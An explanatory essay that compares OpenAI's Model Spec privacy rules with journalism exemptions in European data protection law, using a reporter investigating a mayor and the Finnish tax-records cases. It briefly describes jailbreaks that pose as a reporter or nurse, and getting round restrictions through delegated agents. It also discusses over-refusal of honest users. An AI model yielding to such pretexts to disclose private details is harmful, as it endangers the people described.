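# Whether AI behaviour policies should contain public-interest exemptions like those in press and privacy law

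## What a public-interest exemption is and why an AI policy might need one

A public-interest exemption is a clause that lifts a rule when breaking it serves the public, for example by exposing wrongdoing. Privacy law in many countries contains one for journalism, because reporters collect and publish facts that their subjects would often rather keep private. The companies that build AI models now write their own rules on personal data (any information about an identifiable living person), and these rules could contain a similar exemption. It is hard to settle whether they should, mainly because a model can do little to check who is asking and why.

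A user might tell a chatbot that she reports for a local newspaper and ask it to find out which properties the mayor owns and where he lives. She may have good reasons. If the council has just rezoned some farmland, she may want to know whether he owns any of it, and his address could matter if local law requires a mayor to live in the town. In many countries she could get the ownership records from the land registry for a small fee. But a man who blames the mayor for his eviction could send the same message to get the mayor's address.

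The chatbot's response depends partly on its model specification, a developer's written statement of how its AI models should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company trains its models to follow the document and evaluates them against it, and admits that the models do not yet fully match it. Some of its rules are defaults, which users can change by asking, and others are hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) placed privacy among the hard rules. A reporter therefore cannot get around the privacy rule by explaining her story, however good it is, so any exemption has to be written into the document itself.

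People try to get around hard rules with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its rules forbid. In a common kind, the user poses as a nurse, a police officer or a novelist doing research. A pretext is a false claim of role or purpose made to obtain what an exemption allows. Without an exemption, someone who pretends to be a reporter has to trick the model into breaking its rules. If an exemption is carelessly worded, the model gives out the address while following its rules, and the pretender can learn from the published text which claim to make.

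The model has few ways to check such a claim. In an ordinary conversation it receives text, sometimes with files or images, and the user supplies nearly all of it. OpenAI concedes that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, her intent or what she will do with the answer. A registry clerk who doubts a caller can ring the newsroom back. A chatbot with web search can confirm that the newspaper employs a reporter of that name, but not that she is the person typing. Past conversations help somewhat. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version of the spec has new guidance on how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. A year of questions about council budgets would make the reporter's claim easier to believe, though a patient liar could have written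 the same questions.

### Two rights and the duties that follow from them

European law gives both the mayor and the reporter a right to rely on. The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 states, protects private and family life, home and correspondence in Article 8 (reproduced on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *European Convention on Human Rights* page). Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including receiving and passing on information without interference by a public authority. The state may intrude on private life if the law provides for it and a democratic society needs it, among other things to protect the rights of others. It may restrict expression on similar terms, including to protect someone's reputation or keep information confidential. Each right can therefore be limited to protect the other, but the articles don't specify by how much. The European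 Court of Human Rights treats the two rights as equal and expects states to balance them.

The Convention is addressed to states. Newspapers, companies and individuals get most of their day-to-day duties from data protection law, which in the European Union means the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It governs the "processing" of personal data, which includes almost anything done with the data, such as collecting, storing, consulting, using or sharing it. Anyone who processes personal data needs a lawful basis, such as the consent of the person it describes or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override. They must collect no more than they need and keep it accurate and secure. They must also normally inform the people they hold data about, show them the data on request, and in some circumstances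 correct or erase it. Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, political opinions and criminal convictions.

These duties are sensible for a bank or a supermarket loyalty scheme, but they would make the story about the mayor almost impossible to report. The reporter would have to tell him, perhaps months before publication, that she had opened a file on his land deals. He could ask for a copy and for any available information about where the data came from, which might identify the planning clerk who tipped her off. He could also object to her continuing. If the file mentioned an old fraud conviction, she would need specific legal authority to hold that fact at all. The GDPR has general exceptions that would relax some of these duties, for instance where notice would defeat the purpose of the work, but she would have to argue about them with the mayor while she was still investigating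 him. Journalists could still publish restaurant reviews and football reports under these rules, but not most stories about people who do not want the coverage.

British law shows how many rules an exemption has to lift. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the exemption for journalism can remove the need for a lawful basis for using personal data, the rules on consent, the limits on sensitive and criminal data, most of the rights of the people described, and the restrictions on sending data abroad. It can also remove the duty to consult the regulator before high-risk processing. The duty to keep the data secure always stays in place.

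### What Article 85 provides

Article 85(1) of the GDPR requires every member state to reconcile, by law, the protection of personal data with freedom of expression and information, including for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression. Under Article 85(2), states must exempt processing for those four purposes from seven chapters, which make up most of the regulation, if the exemptions are necessary to reconcile the two rights. The chapters cover the basic principles, the rights of the people described, the duties of those who hold the data, transfers abroad, regulators, cooperation between regulators, and a group of special situations.

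The list leaves out the chapter on remedies. In *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union therefore held that states cannot use Article 85 to take away a person's right to complain to a regulator, go to court or claim compensation. The court also held that states cannot use the article to exempt any purpose beyond the four it names. For those purposes, the protection covers research before publication, including material that a journalist gathers but decides not to use. It would cover the mayor's property records while they were still notes.

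The GDPR does not define journalism. Under its preamble, the word should be read broadly, but the court reads the exemptions strictly, and in 2026 it tied "journalistic purposes" to editorial work, fact-checking and professional ethics.

Article 85 is addressed to governments and gives a reporter no claim on an AI company's help. A developer could still use it as an imperfect precedent. A data protection law without an exemption would forbid the investigation and punish the reporter for continuing, but a chatbot that refuses her only withholds its help, and she can still go to the land registry. This makes an exemption less pressing in an AI policy, though the need grows as more research relies on such tools. A newspaper that invokes the exemption may also have to justify itself later, with evidence, before a regulator or a judge, whereas a model has to decide within seconds and can't take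 back an address it has disclosed.

### Three ways to word the test

Any exemption needs a test for who or what qualifies. A status test grants the exemption because of who someone is. Suppose a country lets only holders of an official press card consult a register of politicians' home addresses. A clerk can apply that rule quickly, but it admits a celebrity columnist and excludes a retired accountant who exposed politicians' land deals on her own website. It also gives whoever issues the cards some power over who may investigate.

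A purpose test depends on what the information is for. Suppose the same register is open to anyone preparing a publication about how politicians do their jobs. The accountant would now get access, but so would a debt collector who claimed to be writing a newsletter, unless the clerk asked to see an issue.

Under a balancing test, someone weighs privacy against free expression case by case, using listed factors. A judge deciding whether a newspaper may report that a mayor spent a month in a clinic for alcohol dependence would consider the office he holds, whether he missed decisions he should have taken, how the newspaper got the record, and how publication would affect his family. She would probably not allow the same story about a school caretaker. Balancing works well for cases that nobody foresaw, but it takes facts, time and a competent judge, and the parties cannot be sure of the result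 beforehand.

Laws tend to combine tests of purpose, balancing and status. Article 85 starts from purpose, but it also requires an exemption to be necessary, which involves some balancing. In 2026 the court added a requirement of professional ethics, which is close to a test of status.

### Four answers for an AI developer

A developer could have no exemption at all, as in OpenAI's 2025 text, which ruled out any "good cause" exception for restricted or sensitive material. The best argument for this position is that wrongly refusing the reporter means she has to spend an afternoon at the registry, which is less harmful than wrongly helping the evicted tenant find out where the mayor lives. Scale makes wrongly helping worse, because a lie that gets one person the exemption will tend to work for everyone who copies it, and such lies spread quickly.

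Others would let a stated purpose count, much as Article 85 does. Most people who want to know what a mayor owns have no wish to hurt him, and a blanket refusal shields officials from the scrutiny that press law was written to protect. The model can also check the claim to some extent by comparing the stated purpose with what the user requests. A story about rezoning explains a request for ownership records but does little to explain a request for when the mayor's children leave for school. A false statement also leaves a record, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. That penalty is milder than a lawsuit and may barely affect a liar who has a second account.

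Under verified access, the developer, or a body it trusts, confirms a user's identity or employer outside the conversation and then loosens the rules for that account. Users can then no longer get looser rules by typing a false claim about who they are. Age verification is a partial precedent. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and adults can verify their age to leave that mode. Age is much easier to verify than journalism, though. A scheme based on employers would suit the staff of large newspapers but do little for the accountant with the website, and it could endanger a reporter whose government wants to see the list of verified users.

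The remaining answer is to write no exemption and leave each case to the model's judgement. Its advocates can point out that the request about the mayor contains two requests. A model free to judge could help with the ownership records, decline to give the address, and offer to check whether the mayor meets the residence rule without revealing where he lives. A rule drafted in advance would have to anticipate that combination and many others. Developers already differ in how much they rely on the model's judgement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's equivalent, the Claude Constitution, which emphasises character and virtue.

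OpenAI objects to relying on judgement alone because intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make. If the only instruction is to be helpful and safe, the model makes every decision about what to refuse, and the public has no text to argue over. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, says that models also need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address.

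## OpenAI's Model Spec and its refusal of a "good cause" exception

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec covered privacy in a rule of two short paragraphs. The rule left models little room for judgement when a user asked about someone else's private life, and it excluded the kind of exemption that Article 85 requires governments to provide. OpenAI has revised the document at least three times since then, so some of this wording may no longer be in force.

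### Five levels of authority

OpenAI gave each instruction one of five levels of authority, and the higher level takes precedence in a conflict. Root rules, at the top, come only from the Model Spec itself, and no message in a conversation can change them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or user group through added messages that the user may never see. Next come instructions from the businesses that build products on the model, which OpenAI calls developers, and then instructions from users. Guidelines are the weakest level, and even a hint can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

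Privacy was a root rule, so if a newspaper built a research tool on OpenAI's model and told the model that every user was on its staff, the model would still have to refuse to give out a private address. OpenAI could not lift the rule for that newspaper with a system message either. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this arrangement to September 2025, when the company renamed the top level from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above the system level, which had previously had equal authority. The change matters for verified access because OpenAI can use the system level to adjust its rules to a user's age. To loosen the privacy rule for verified reporters in the same way, it would have to move part of the rule down a level or write the exception into the root text.

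OpenAI also told its models not to let a user's message affect how they interpret a higher rule, whether the message gives an order or makes a moral argument. That includes a reporter's argument that voters need to know something. Adding a separate root principle in favour of public-interest reporting would not help her, because the model defaults to inaction when two root principles conflict, which here means refusing her request. Under this scheme, an exemption could only work as a limit written into the privacy rule.

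### What the privacy rule covered

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) listed privacy among the rules in the first draft. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's post on the 2025 version, named both building a bomb and violating someone's privacy as things the model should never help with.

The October 2025 rule began by requiring OpenAI's models to refuse requests for another person's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". OpenAI did not explain why public availability makes no difference, but one plausible reason is that information is safer when it is harder to find. An address that takes an afternoon to find in a court file is safer than one that takes five seconds, because few angry people will search for that long.

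OpenAI's Model Spec said that whether information is private depended "in part on context". The same mobile number is public when painted on a plumber's van but private in the records of a women's refuge. Elsewhere, OpenAI put sensitive personal data in a category called restricted content, together with dangerous instructions, and allowed that category no contextual exceptions apart from the one for transformations. The two statements are consistent if context helps to decide whether a fact is private but no longer matters once the model has decided that it is. The model could still conclude that a minister's fraud conviction, which every newspaper reported at the time, is not private, in which case no exemption would be needed.

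The Model Spec gave public figures less privacy protection. It said the model should be able to provide information about them that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm if disclosed, with a citation where possible. In OpenAI's example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email. The right answer gives the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI marked a refusal on privacy grounds as a violation. When the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model declines and offers to help the user get in touch through official channels if it knows the purpose. A good reason for asking may therefore change which office the model suggests, but the model still won't give out the personal number.

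In another example, a user who wants to propose a business partnership to a company called Acme asks for a list of all its employees, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI's approved answer declines to share the private details, even those that have leaked online, and suggests a better way to approach Acme. The rejected answers include a flat refusal and a detailed plan for getting the data. In the plan, the model scrapes professional networking sites for names, guesses each person's email address from the company's usual pattern, sends test messages to see which ones bounce, and looks up home addresses on Chicago's property map. In a third example, a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the model should supply their contact details, since the agents want customers to have them.

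OpenAI listed an unhelpful refusal among the violations in all three examples, so it counted both refusing too much and disclosing too much as errors. None of the examples involves a reporter, a researcher or a whistleblower.

The rule gives no clear answer for the reporter who wants to know what land her mayor owns. Ownership records are public in many countries, which counts in her favour. But Chicago's property map is public too, and using it to find home addresses was part of the rejected Acme plan. The condition about harm is a bigger obstacle. If the mayor bought farmland shortly before the council rezoned it, disclosure will harm him a good deal, for the same reason that the story is worth printing. OpenAI did not distinguish between the harm of having a stranger at the door and the harm of losing an election. A cautious model could therefore apply the rule to protect officials from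 the disclosures that a journalism exemption is meant to allow.

The allowance for public figures depends on the person described and the kind of information, regardless of who is asking. The evicted tenant and the reporter both get the mayor's office number, so neither gains anything by lying. This is one strength that any exemption would do well to keep.

### Material the user already has

OpenAI's one exception for restricted content, the transformation exception, also does not depend on who the user is. A model may translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode, reformat or correct the grammar of text the user supplies, even if it would have to refuse to produce the same text from scratch. In the document's example, a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the spreadsheet, and refusing is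 a violation.

OpenAI's reason is that translating or reformatting material adds little to the harm someone who already has it can do, especially as many simpler tools can do the same. It also wanted to allow legitimate work such as content moderation, which involves sorting large amounts of unpleasant text. The model should assume that the user has the right to provide the content. This assumption is generous to a newspaper working from leaked files, and roughly parallels the American rule that sometimes protects publishing material that someone else obtained unlawfully.

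The 2025 text set strict limits on this exception. The model could use only what was in the user's own input, and could not add new restricted material, fill in missing parts, or follow a link or a title to fetch the rest. The exception also covered only information, so a user could not get a model to carry out a forbidden action by calling it a translation.

Suppose a planning clerk sends the reporter 400 pages of council emails in Portuguese. The model can translate them and list every payment they mention by date. It should not try to identify a buyer whose name has been blacked out, or search for private details about the buyer in a second sale that the emails mention. The exception therefore helps a reporter who already has a source more than one who is just starting, and it helps people like the retired accountant with a website least, because they are less likely to receive leaks.

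The claim that the model adds little risk is also weaker when the data is hard to use without it. Anyone could copy the phone numbers out of a tidy alumni directory by hand, so a model that does this adds little danger. But if a few hundred judges' home addresses are scattered through two million stolen messages, hardly anyone could use the messages as they are, and a model that turns them into a sorted list adds most of the danger. OpenAI noted that it might address this kind of misuse by other means, such as blocking particular requests or monitoring for unusual activity, because the model often lacks the context to decide.

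The passage on transformations also ruled out a public-interest exemption: "There is no 'good cause' exception for the restricted and sensitive content policies". OpenAI added that the model should not supply new disallowed material even for research or analysis that seems legitimate. The word "seems" implies that the model will refuse some people who are telling the truth about their purpose.

The sentence is a little loosely worded. It covers "sensitive" as well as restricted content, yet the document allowed sensitive content, such as gore, in news or medical contexts, which many people would call good causes. It most likely means that a suitable context can make sensitive content acceptable, but a user's worthy motive doesn't allow the model to go beyond the rules. This ambiguity doesn't affect personal data, because the general statement on restricted content had already ruled out contextual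 exceptions.

### Where news and history do count

Several neighbouring rules in OpenAI's 2025 text did make room for journalism, history or education.

| Subject | Level | Contexts in which the model could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Private or sensitive personal information | Root | None, once the information counts as private |
| Dangerous instructions, such as drug recipes | Root | None, though the model could give a general overview |
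| Extremist material | Root | News reporting, historical analysis, education, if factual or critical |
| Hateful content about protected groups | Root | Critical, analytical or educational discussion |
| Erotica and extreme gore | System | Scientific, historical, news, artistic and other suitable contexts |

Root rules can have contextual exceptions. The rules on extremism and hate were root rules, as the privacy rule was, and OpenAI chose to write an exception for propaganda but not for personal data.

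Some of this difference is justified. In one example, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI's approved answer quotes a line from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet, labels it as propaganda and explains that such language is dehumanising. A rejected answer quotes the same line and remarks that the slogan was common at the time. Anyone can tell the good answer from the bad one without knowing who asked, because the context that matters is the model's own text around the quotation. Adding an explanation to a home address makes no difference, because a stalker will skip the explanation and use the address.

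The exception for gore relies more on the user's account of his purpose. A man who says he is writing a news report about a battlefield hospital may be lying. If he is, he gets a gruesome description he was not meant to have, but it is hard to name anyone else who suffers. A lie told to get someone's address harms that person, who is not in the conversation and cannot object.

This reasoning supports OpenAI's refusal to consider context for addresses, phone numbers and daily routines, which are dangerous because they help someone find or contact a person. It is much weaker for information about how an official uses his office, such as a mayor's undeclared stake in a building firm. Publishing that fact harms him by informing voters, not by helping anyone find or contact him. The surrounding text therefore matters, for instance whether the claim has a source and whether the model separates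 what the records show from what people suspect. The comparison with dangerous instructions also fails here, because a newspaper can expose a drug laboratory without printing the recipe but can't expose the mayor's stake without disclosing it.

Even the rule on dangerous instructions provided for a partial answer, which the privacy rule did not. A model could describe methamphetamine's components and dangers in general terms but leave out quantities, temperatures and durations. The equivalent for the mayor would be to confirm that he lives inside the town boundary without saying where. Similarly, the document's general advice is that if someone wants forbidden help towards a permissible goal, the model should decline that help and suggest another route. For example, a user who wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim should get advice on appealing the insurer's decision.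 The reporter could likewise expect to be referred to the land registry.

### The user who pretends to be someone else

OpenAI explained its worry about pretexts most plainly in a rule about politics. The 2025 text barred models from writing political persuasion tailored to a particular person or demographic group. In OpenAI's example, a 41-year-old man with two young daughters says he is thinking of voting for one candidate, describes his interest in AI policy, and asks the model to change his mind. The model should not tailor its persuasion to him, even though he asked for it and is the only person the answer could manipulate. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get round the rule by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

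The same reasoning largely applies to personal data. If a model gave people's details to anyone who claimed to be the person concerned, to have that person's consent, or to be writing about that person for a newspaper, such claims would soon be worthless. But the man in the example still gets some help. The approved answer picks out issues that a father with an interest in AI might want to look at, and gives him the general case for the other candidate. OpenAI marked a bare refusal as a violation. He loses the tailored pitch but keeps most of what he needed, while a reporter whose whole story depends on one private fact fares worse under the privacy rule.

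OpenAI did not apply this worry in every case. A user who says he runs a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should get an answer, although a thief could type the same words. OpenAI admitted that this is not ideal, but thought it impractical to withhold all knowledge that someone might misuse, and relied on its usage policies to deal with users who lie. Much of the contrast comes from the difference in potential harm. A list of common shoplifting methods, without detailed instructions, gives a thief little new information, and the loss falls on shops in general, whereas a home address can lead to an attack on one identifiable person.

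OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour was a further obstacle to any exemption based on purpose, because it told models never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to comply. When someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it, and asking whether the user means to build the bomb counts as a violation. The rule makes sense where most users are innocent and the others would lie about their intent. But a clerk applying a purpose test has to ask what the information is for, so such a privacy exemption would need to depart from this rule or rely on what the user volunteered.

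### OpenAI's reasons for explicit rules, and its tests

In March 2026 OpenAI explained why it writes detailed rules. A public text lets outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake, and it gives staff in different departments a common vocabulary. Rules also settle many small judgement calls in advance, so that similar requests get similar answers. They can make up for a model's lack of intelligence too, although OpenAI thinks this need is shrinking.

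The reason most relevant to privacy is that a model has little information about its user, and improving the model does not change this. If a stranger sends three sentences, even a brilliant model has only those three sentences to go on. OpenAI's refusal of a "good cause" exception follows fairly naturally from this. The reasons about public debate could equally support a written exemption, because people can read and criticise an exemption as easily as a prohibition.

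OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs interpretation and rulings to go with it. In press law, courts supply those rulings, often in cases where a newspaper and a public figure both had reasonable arguments. The Model Spec uses examples instead, and the ones under the 2025 privacy rule are easy, because hardly anyone thinks a stranger should have the mayor's mobile number or a whole company's credit card details. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 version is similarly that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A reporter asking about a mayor's land would have been a more useful example than the one about Acme.

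Alongside the March post, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a few representative examples. OpenAI also published a chart of how well successive models comply with each section. It interprets the results as a real and broad improvement, slightly inflated because the tests judge older models by newer rules. The scores are weak evidence about privacy because the privacy rule is in the section called "Stay in bounds", which also covers explosives, song lyrics and suicide. The section's overall score could rise even if the handling of personal data got worse.

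A compliance score also doesn't measure whether the rule is a good one. If the 2025 rule requires a model to refuse an honest reporter, the refusal counts as a success. Measuring the harm done under the rule would require putting the same request to a model many times, with true and false stories attached, and counting both the addresses it gives to people who lie and the public records it withholds from people with good reasons.

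In the same post, OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec. One is that a model can learn the right behaviour in training for the wrong reason and then act differently in a new situation. If the privacy rule had an exemption for reporters, a model trained on it might learn that a claim to be from the press relaxes rules in general, and apply that to a request about explosives. Wording the exemption narrowly would not prevent this. The developer would also have to train and test the model on cases where the claim should make no difference.

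### Revisions since October 2025

The December 2025 revision added principles for teenage users, and OpenAI describes the rest as minor edits and clarifications in its notes. The version of 18 August 2026 added more on teenagers, guidance on questions that rest on false premises, and a section on being clear about what the model can and cannot do. It also dropped some outdated guidance for older models. The notes list no change to the privacy rule, though they mention "a few other small changes" without itemising them.

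OpenAI rewrote much more of the document on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and the Spec still the only source of root rules. But in explaining what root rules are for, OpenAI now puts less weight on preventing physical harm and more on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". Mowshowitz considers this a change for the worse. For a reporter, it suggests that privacy is now more central to what OpenAI treats as non-negotiable.

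Other changes in the same version might help her. Mowshowitz writes that under the new guidance on context, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information. Newsroom America reports that the value of care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms. In journalism, those people include the subject of the story, and those norms include checking facts and asking the subject for a reply. A model could use such norms to help a reporter work responsibly with information it is already free to give her, but not to override a root rule.

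The October version also adds a note that models should not get around a restriction by delegation or indirect action. Much research now consists of one AI agent sending others to search. Under this note, a model that may not look up the mayor's private address may not send another agent to find it.

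## The Finnish tax records case, where a broad definition met mass publication

Finland makes its taxpayers' incomes a matter of public record, which few other European countries do. In the early 2000s two Finnish companies printed these records in bulk and then sold them one at a time by text message, saying that this was journalism. The dispute lasted until 2017 and reached both the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights. The judges had to decide how much a broad definition of journalism covers. They also had to explain why a fact might need protection when anyone can already look it up, which OpenAI's privacy rule left unexplained.

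### From the tax office to the mobile phone

The European Court of Human Rights gives the fullest account of the facts in *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017). Satakunnan Markkinapörssi began collecting tax data in 1994 for a newspaper called Veropörssi. In 2002 the paper published 17 issues, each covering one part of the country. Together they named about 1.2 million people and gave their earned income, unearned income and taxable net assets to the nearest €100. The paper listed people alphabetically by municipality and income bracket. The threshold for inclusion was usually a taxable income of between €10,000 and €13,500 a year, so most of the people named had low incomes.

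The judges call this a third of Finnish taxpayers in one passage and a third of the population in another. Finland had about 5.2 million inhabitants at the time, so it cannot have been a third of the population. Other Finnish media also published tax data, but the government estimated that they covered only 50,000 to 100,000 people a year.

In 2003 the company started passing the published data on CD-ROM to Satamedia, a firm with the same owners, which set up a text-message service with a mobile operator. A user who texted the word "tax" with a name and a town received that person's income and assets for about €2. Both the newspaper and the service removed people who asked.

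Anyone could read the records at a local tax office, but the authorities did not put them online, and at the time only journalists could get them in electronic form. From 2001 journalists had to tick two boxes on the order form, one declaring a journalistic purpose and the other promising not to publish the information as a list. When the companies ordered data, the tax board consulted the Data Protection Ombudsman, then told the companies they could not have the data if Veropörssi kept its usual form. The companies cancelled the order and paid people to collect the records by hand at the tax offices.

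They did not lie, so this was not a pretext. The order form is still an interesting precedent for an AI policy, because applicants must make a promise about the result as well as state their purpose. Anyone can check whether a newspaper has printed a list, even if a clerk cannot tell whether the applicant really intends to do journalism.

### The 2008 test

The Ombudsman asked Finland's Data Protection Board, which could issue bans, to stop both the lists and the text service. The Board refused, and the Helsinki Administrative Court agreed, partly because the data was already public. On further appeal, the Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's judges how to interpret the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the predecessor of the GDPR. The Directive required exemptions for processing "solely for journalistic purposes".

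In *Veropörssi* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that an activity is journalistic if its sole object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. The activity can use any medium, including text messages, and can be run for profit, since professional journalism may need some commercial success to exist. The court, now called the Court of Justice of the European Union, narrowed this test in 2026, but the Finnish judges had to apply the broader 2008 version.

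The exemption also covers everyone engaged in journalism, whether or not they work for a media company. The court applied this principle in 2019 in the case of Sergejs Buivids, who had filmed police officers and posted the video online. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Third-Party Intervention*, a submission to the Strasbourg court, cites the case as establishing that the exemption is not limited to professionals. It may extend to someone who records a single event and uploads it to a large platform. Amateurs must still meet the test of purpose, so a video posted to humiliate a neighbour would not qualify merely because the public can watch it. An AI policy that exempted only people with press cards would therefore be stricter than European law, though amateurs' claims are harder to check because there is no newsroom to confirm them.

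The European Court of Justice limited its broad definition in two ways. States may lift data protection rules for journalism only as far as strictly necessary, and data stays protected after publication. Finnish law had exempted files of unaltered, already published data from its data protection statute. The court rejected this because a state could then strip people of protection simply by publishing their data. Finland repealed the provision in 2010.

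Even with these limits, the definition excludes very little. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who gave the court an independent opinion before it ruled, had proposed that the information must concern matters of public interest, but the court left that condition out. Almost anything in print, even a telephone directory, discloses information to the public, so the Finnish court had to find another way to distinguish a newspaper's story from a catalogue of incomes.

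Kokott's opinion was more useful on how to decide whether a purpose is journalistic. She argued that judges should look at objective features, because nobody can verify what a publisher says its purpose is. A printed list is published for everyone, regardless of who is curious about whom. People use a text-message service only to look up a particular person, and they are more likely to be nosy neighbours or lenders checking a customer than citizens following a debate. She also asked why the companies let people opt out of the list if the public needed a complete one, since readers would wrongly conclude that anyone missing paid little or no tax. A model could likewise assess a request by its form rather than by the user's stated purpose.

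### What the Finnish court barred

In 2009, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled on each stage of the business separately. It held that collecting the records and keeping them on file was journalism. If the state could restrict reporters at that stage, it would in effect decide in advance what they could publish.

The judges held that printing the lists was not journalism. Drawing on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, they brought public interest back into the test by asking whether the publication contributed to democratic debate or only satisfied curiosity. The company had published its file "almost verbatim", in effect giving the public its whole research archive, and the judges thought that open debate and scrutiny of the powerful did not require this.

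The text service did not qualify for the exemption, which requires disclosure to the public, because it answered one individual's question about another individual. The court added that it would have reached the same conclusion if the service had sent its answers by some other means.

A chatbot that tells a user what her neighbour earns does much the same thing as the text service, so on this reasoning its developer could not claim that the lookup itself is journalism. A reporter who uses the chatbot might still qualify for the exemption, because gathering information is part of her work, so whether it applies would depend on the user.

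In November 2009, the Data Protection Board barred Markkinapörssi from processing tax data in the way and on the scale it had in 2002, and barred Satamedia from using the data for a text-message service. The companies lost their last Finnish appeal in 2012 and complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Finland had violated their freedom of expression.

### The Strasbourg factors

By then the European Court of Human Rights had settled on a list of factors for weighing privacy against expression. Its Grand Chamber, the panel of 17 judges that hears the most important cases, had set them out in two German cases decided on 7 February 2012.

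In *Von Hannover (No. 2)*, Princess Caroline of Monaco and her husband objected to a photograph of them at a Swiss ski resort, which the German courts had refused to ban. Sjøvoll (2012), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, reports that the Grand Chamber unanimously found no breach of their privacy rights. The photograph accompanied an article about the health of her father, Prince Rainier, which made the article a matter of public interest, according to IHREC (2014), Ireland's human rights commission. The German courts had banned two other photographs because they did not relate to any event of general interest, so whether a picture of the couple was lawful could depend on the story it illustrated.

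In the other case, *Axel Springer*, the tabloid Bild had reported that a well-known television actor had been caught with cocaine. German courts banned the articles about his arrest and conviction, but the publisher won in Strasbourg by 12 votes to 5, according to *Axel Springer v Germany, Grand Chamber finds violation of Article 10* (Mansoori, 2012).

The Grand Chamber applied the factors from these cases to the tax lists in 2017.

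| Factor | What it asks | Result for the Finnish tax data |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to public debate | Does the publication as a whole concern something that matters to the community, or does it only feed curiosity? | The raw lists did not contribute to debate |
| The person's prominence and the subject of the report | Has the person entered public life, and does the report concern that role? | Very few of those listed were public figures |
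| The person's earlier conduct | Had the person courted publicity, for example? | The judges did not discuss it |
| Method of obtaining the information, and its accuracy | Did the publisher act in good faith and get the facts right? | The data was accurate and lawful, but the companies had bypassed the usual route for journalists |
| Content, form and consequences | How did the publisher present the information, and how far did it spread? | The data became far more accessible than parliament had intended |
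| Circumstances of any photographs | Did the photographer work secretly or harass the subject, for example? | Not relevant |
| Severity of the penalty | How heavily did the state punish the publisher? | Finland limited the manner and extent of publication, with no general ban |

The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Finland by 15 votes to 2. McCully (2018) points out in *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland (Eur. Ct. H.R.)* that the Grand Chamber had not previously considered data protection law as a restriction on a media outlet's publishing.

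Most of the majority's reasoning concerns the difference between access and publication. Finland opened its tax records so that citizens could monitor the authorities, and the majority accepted that this served public debate, but this did not mean that printing all of the records did too. The companies argued that readers could use the lists to study how incomes differed by region, profession and sex. The judges said the companies had not explained how readers could do this with columns of raw data. Readers could easily use the lists to rank their neighbours by income, which the majority described as a form of sensationalism, "even voyeurism".

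The companies also argued that publishing more names intruded less on each person, because individuals blend into a long enough list. They may blend in for a reader who leafs through the paper, but anyone looking for a particular person can find the name in an alphabetical list. The majority added that the lists also exposed people who were not in them. The paper printed the name of everyone above the threshold, so a missing name suggested a low income, and the publication therefore revealed something about practically every adult in the country.

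The ruling is weaker evidence for a general rule than the vote suggests. The Strasbourg court checks whether the national courts considered the right factors in balancing the two rights, rather than deciding the balance afresh. If they did, it needs strong reasons to overrule them. Finland also had unusually wide discretion because it opened its tax records when most of Europe keeps them secret. The Grand Chamber held that Finland was allowed to bar the lists, and a country that permitted them might well have won too.

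The ban also had only a limited effect. Markkinapörssi went bankrupt in 2016, but the government told the court that an online service still let anyone request a named person's 2014 tax data and receive it by phone, text or email.

### The dissent

Judges András Sajó and Işıl Karakaş thought it illogical to say that a newspaper that publishes data is not expressing information. They wrote that the court had never before required journalists to add analysis, and that journalism consists first of collecting and presenting facts. In their view, a longer list could even be more valuable, since it gives a more accurate picture of, for example, how income varies with sex or occupation. They also asked why privacy should outweigh publication of 1.2 million names when nobody had objected to the 150,000 that the companies said other media had printed.

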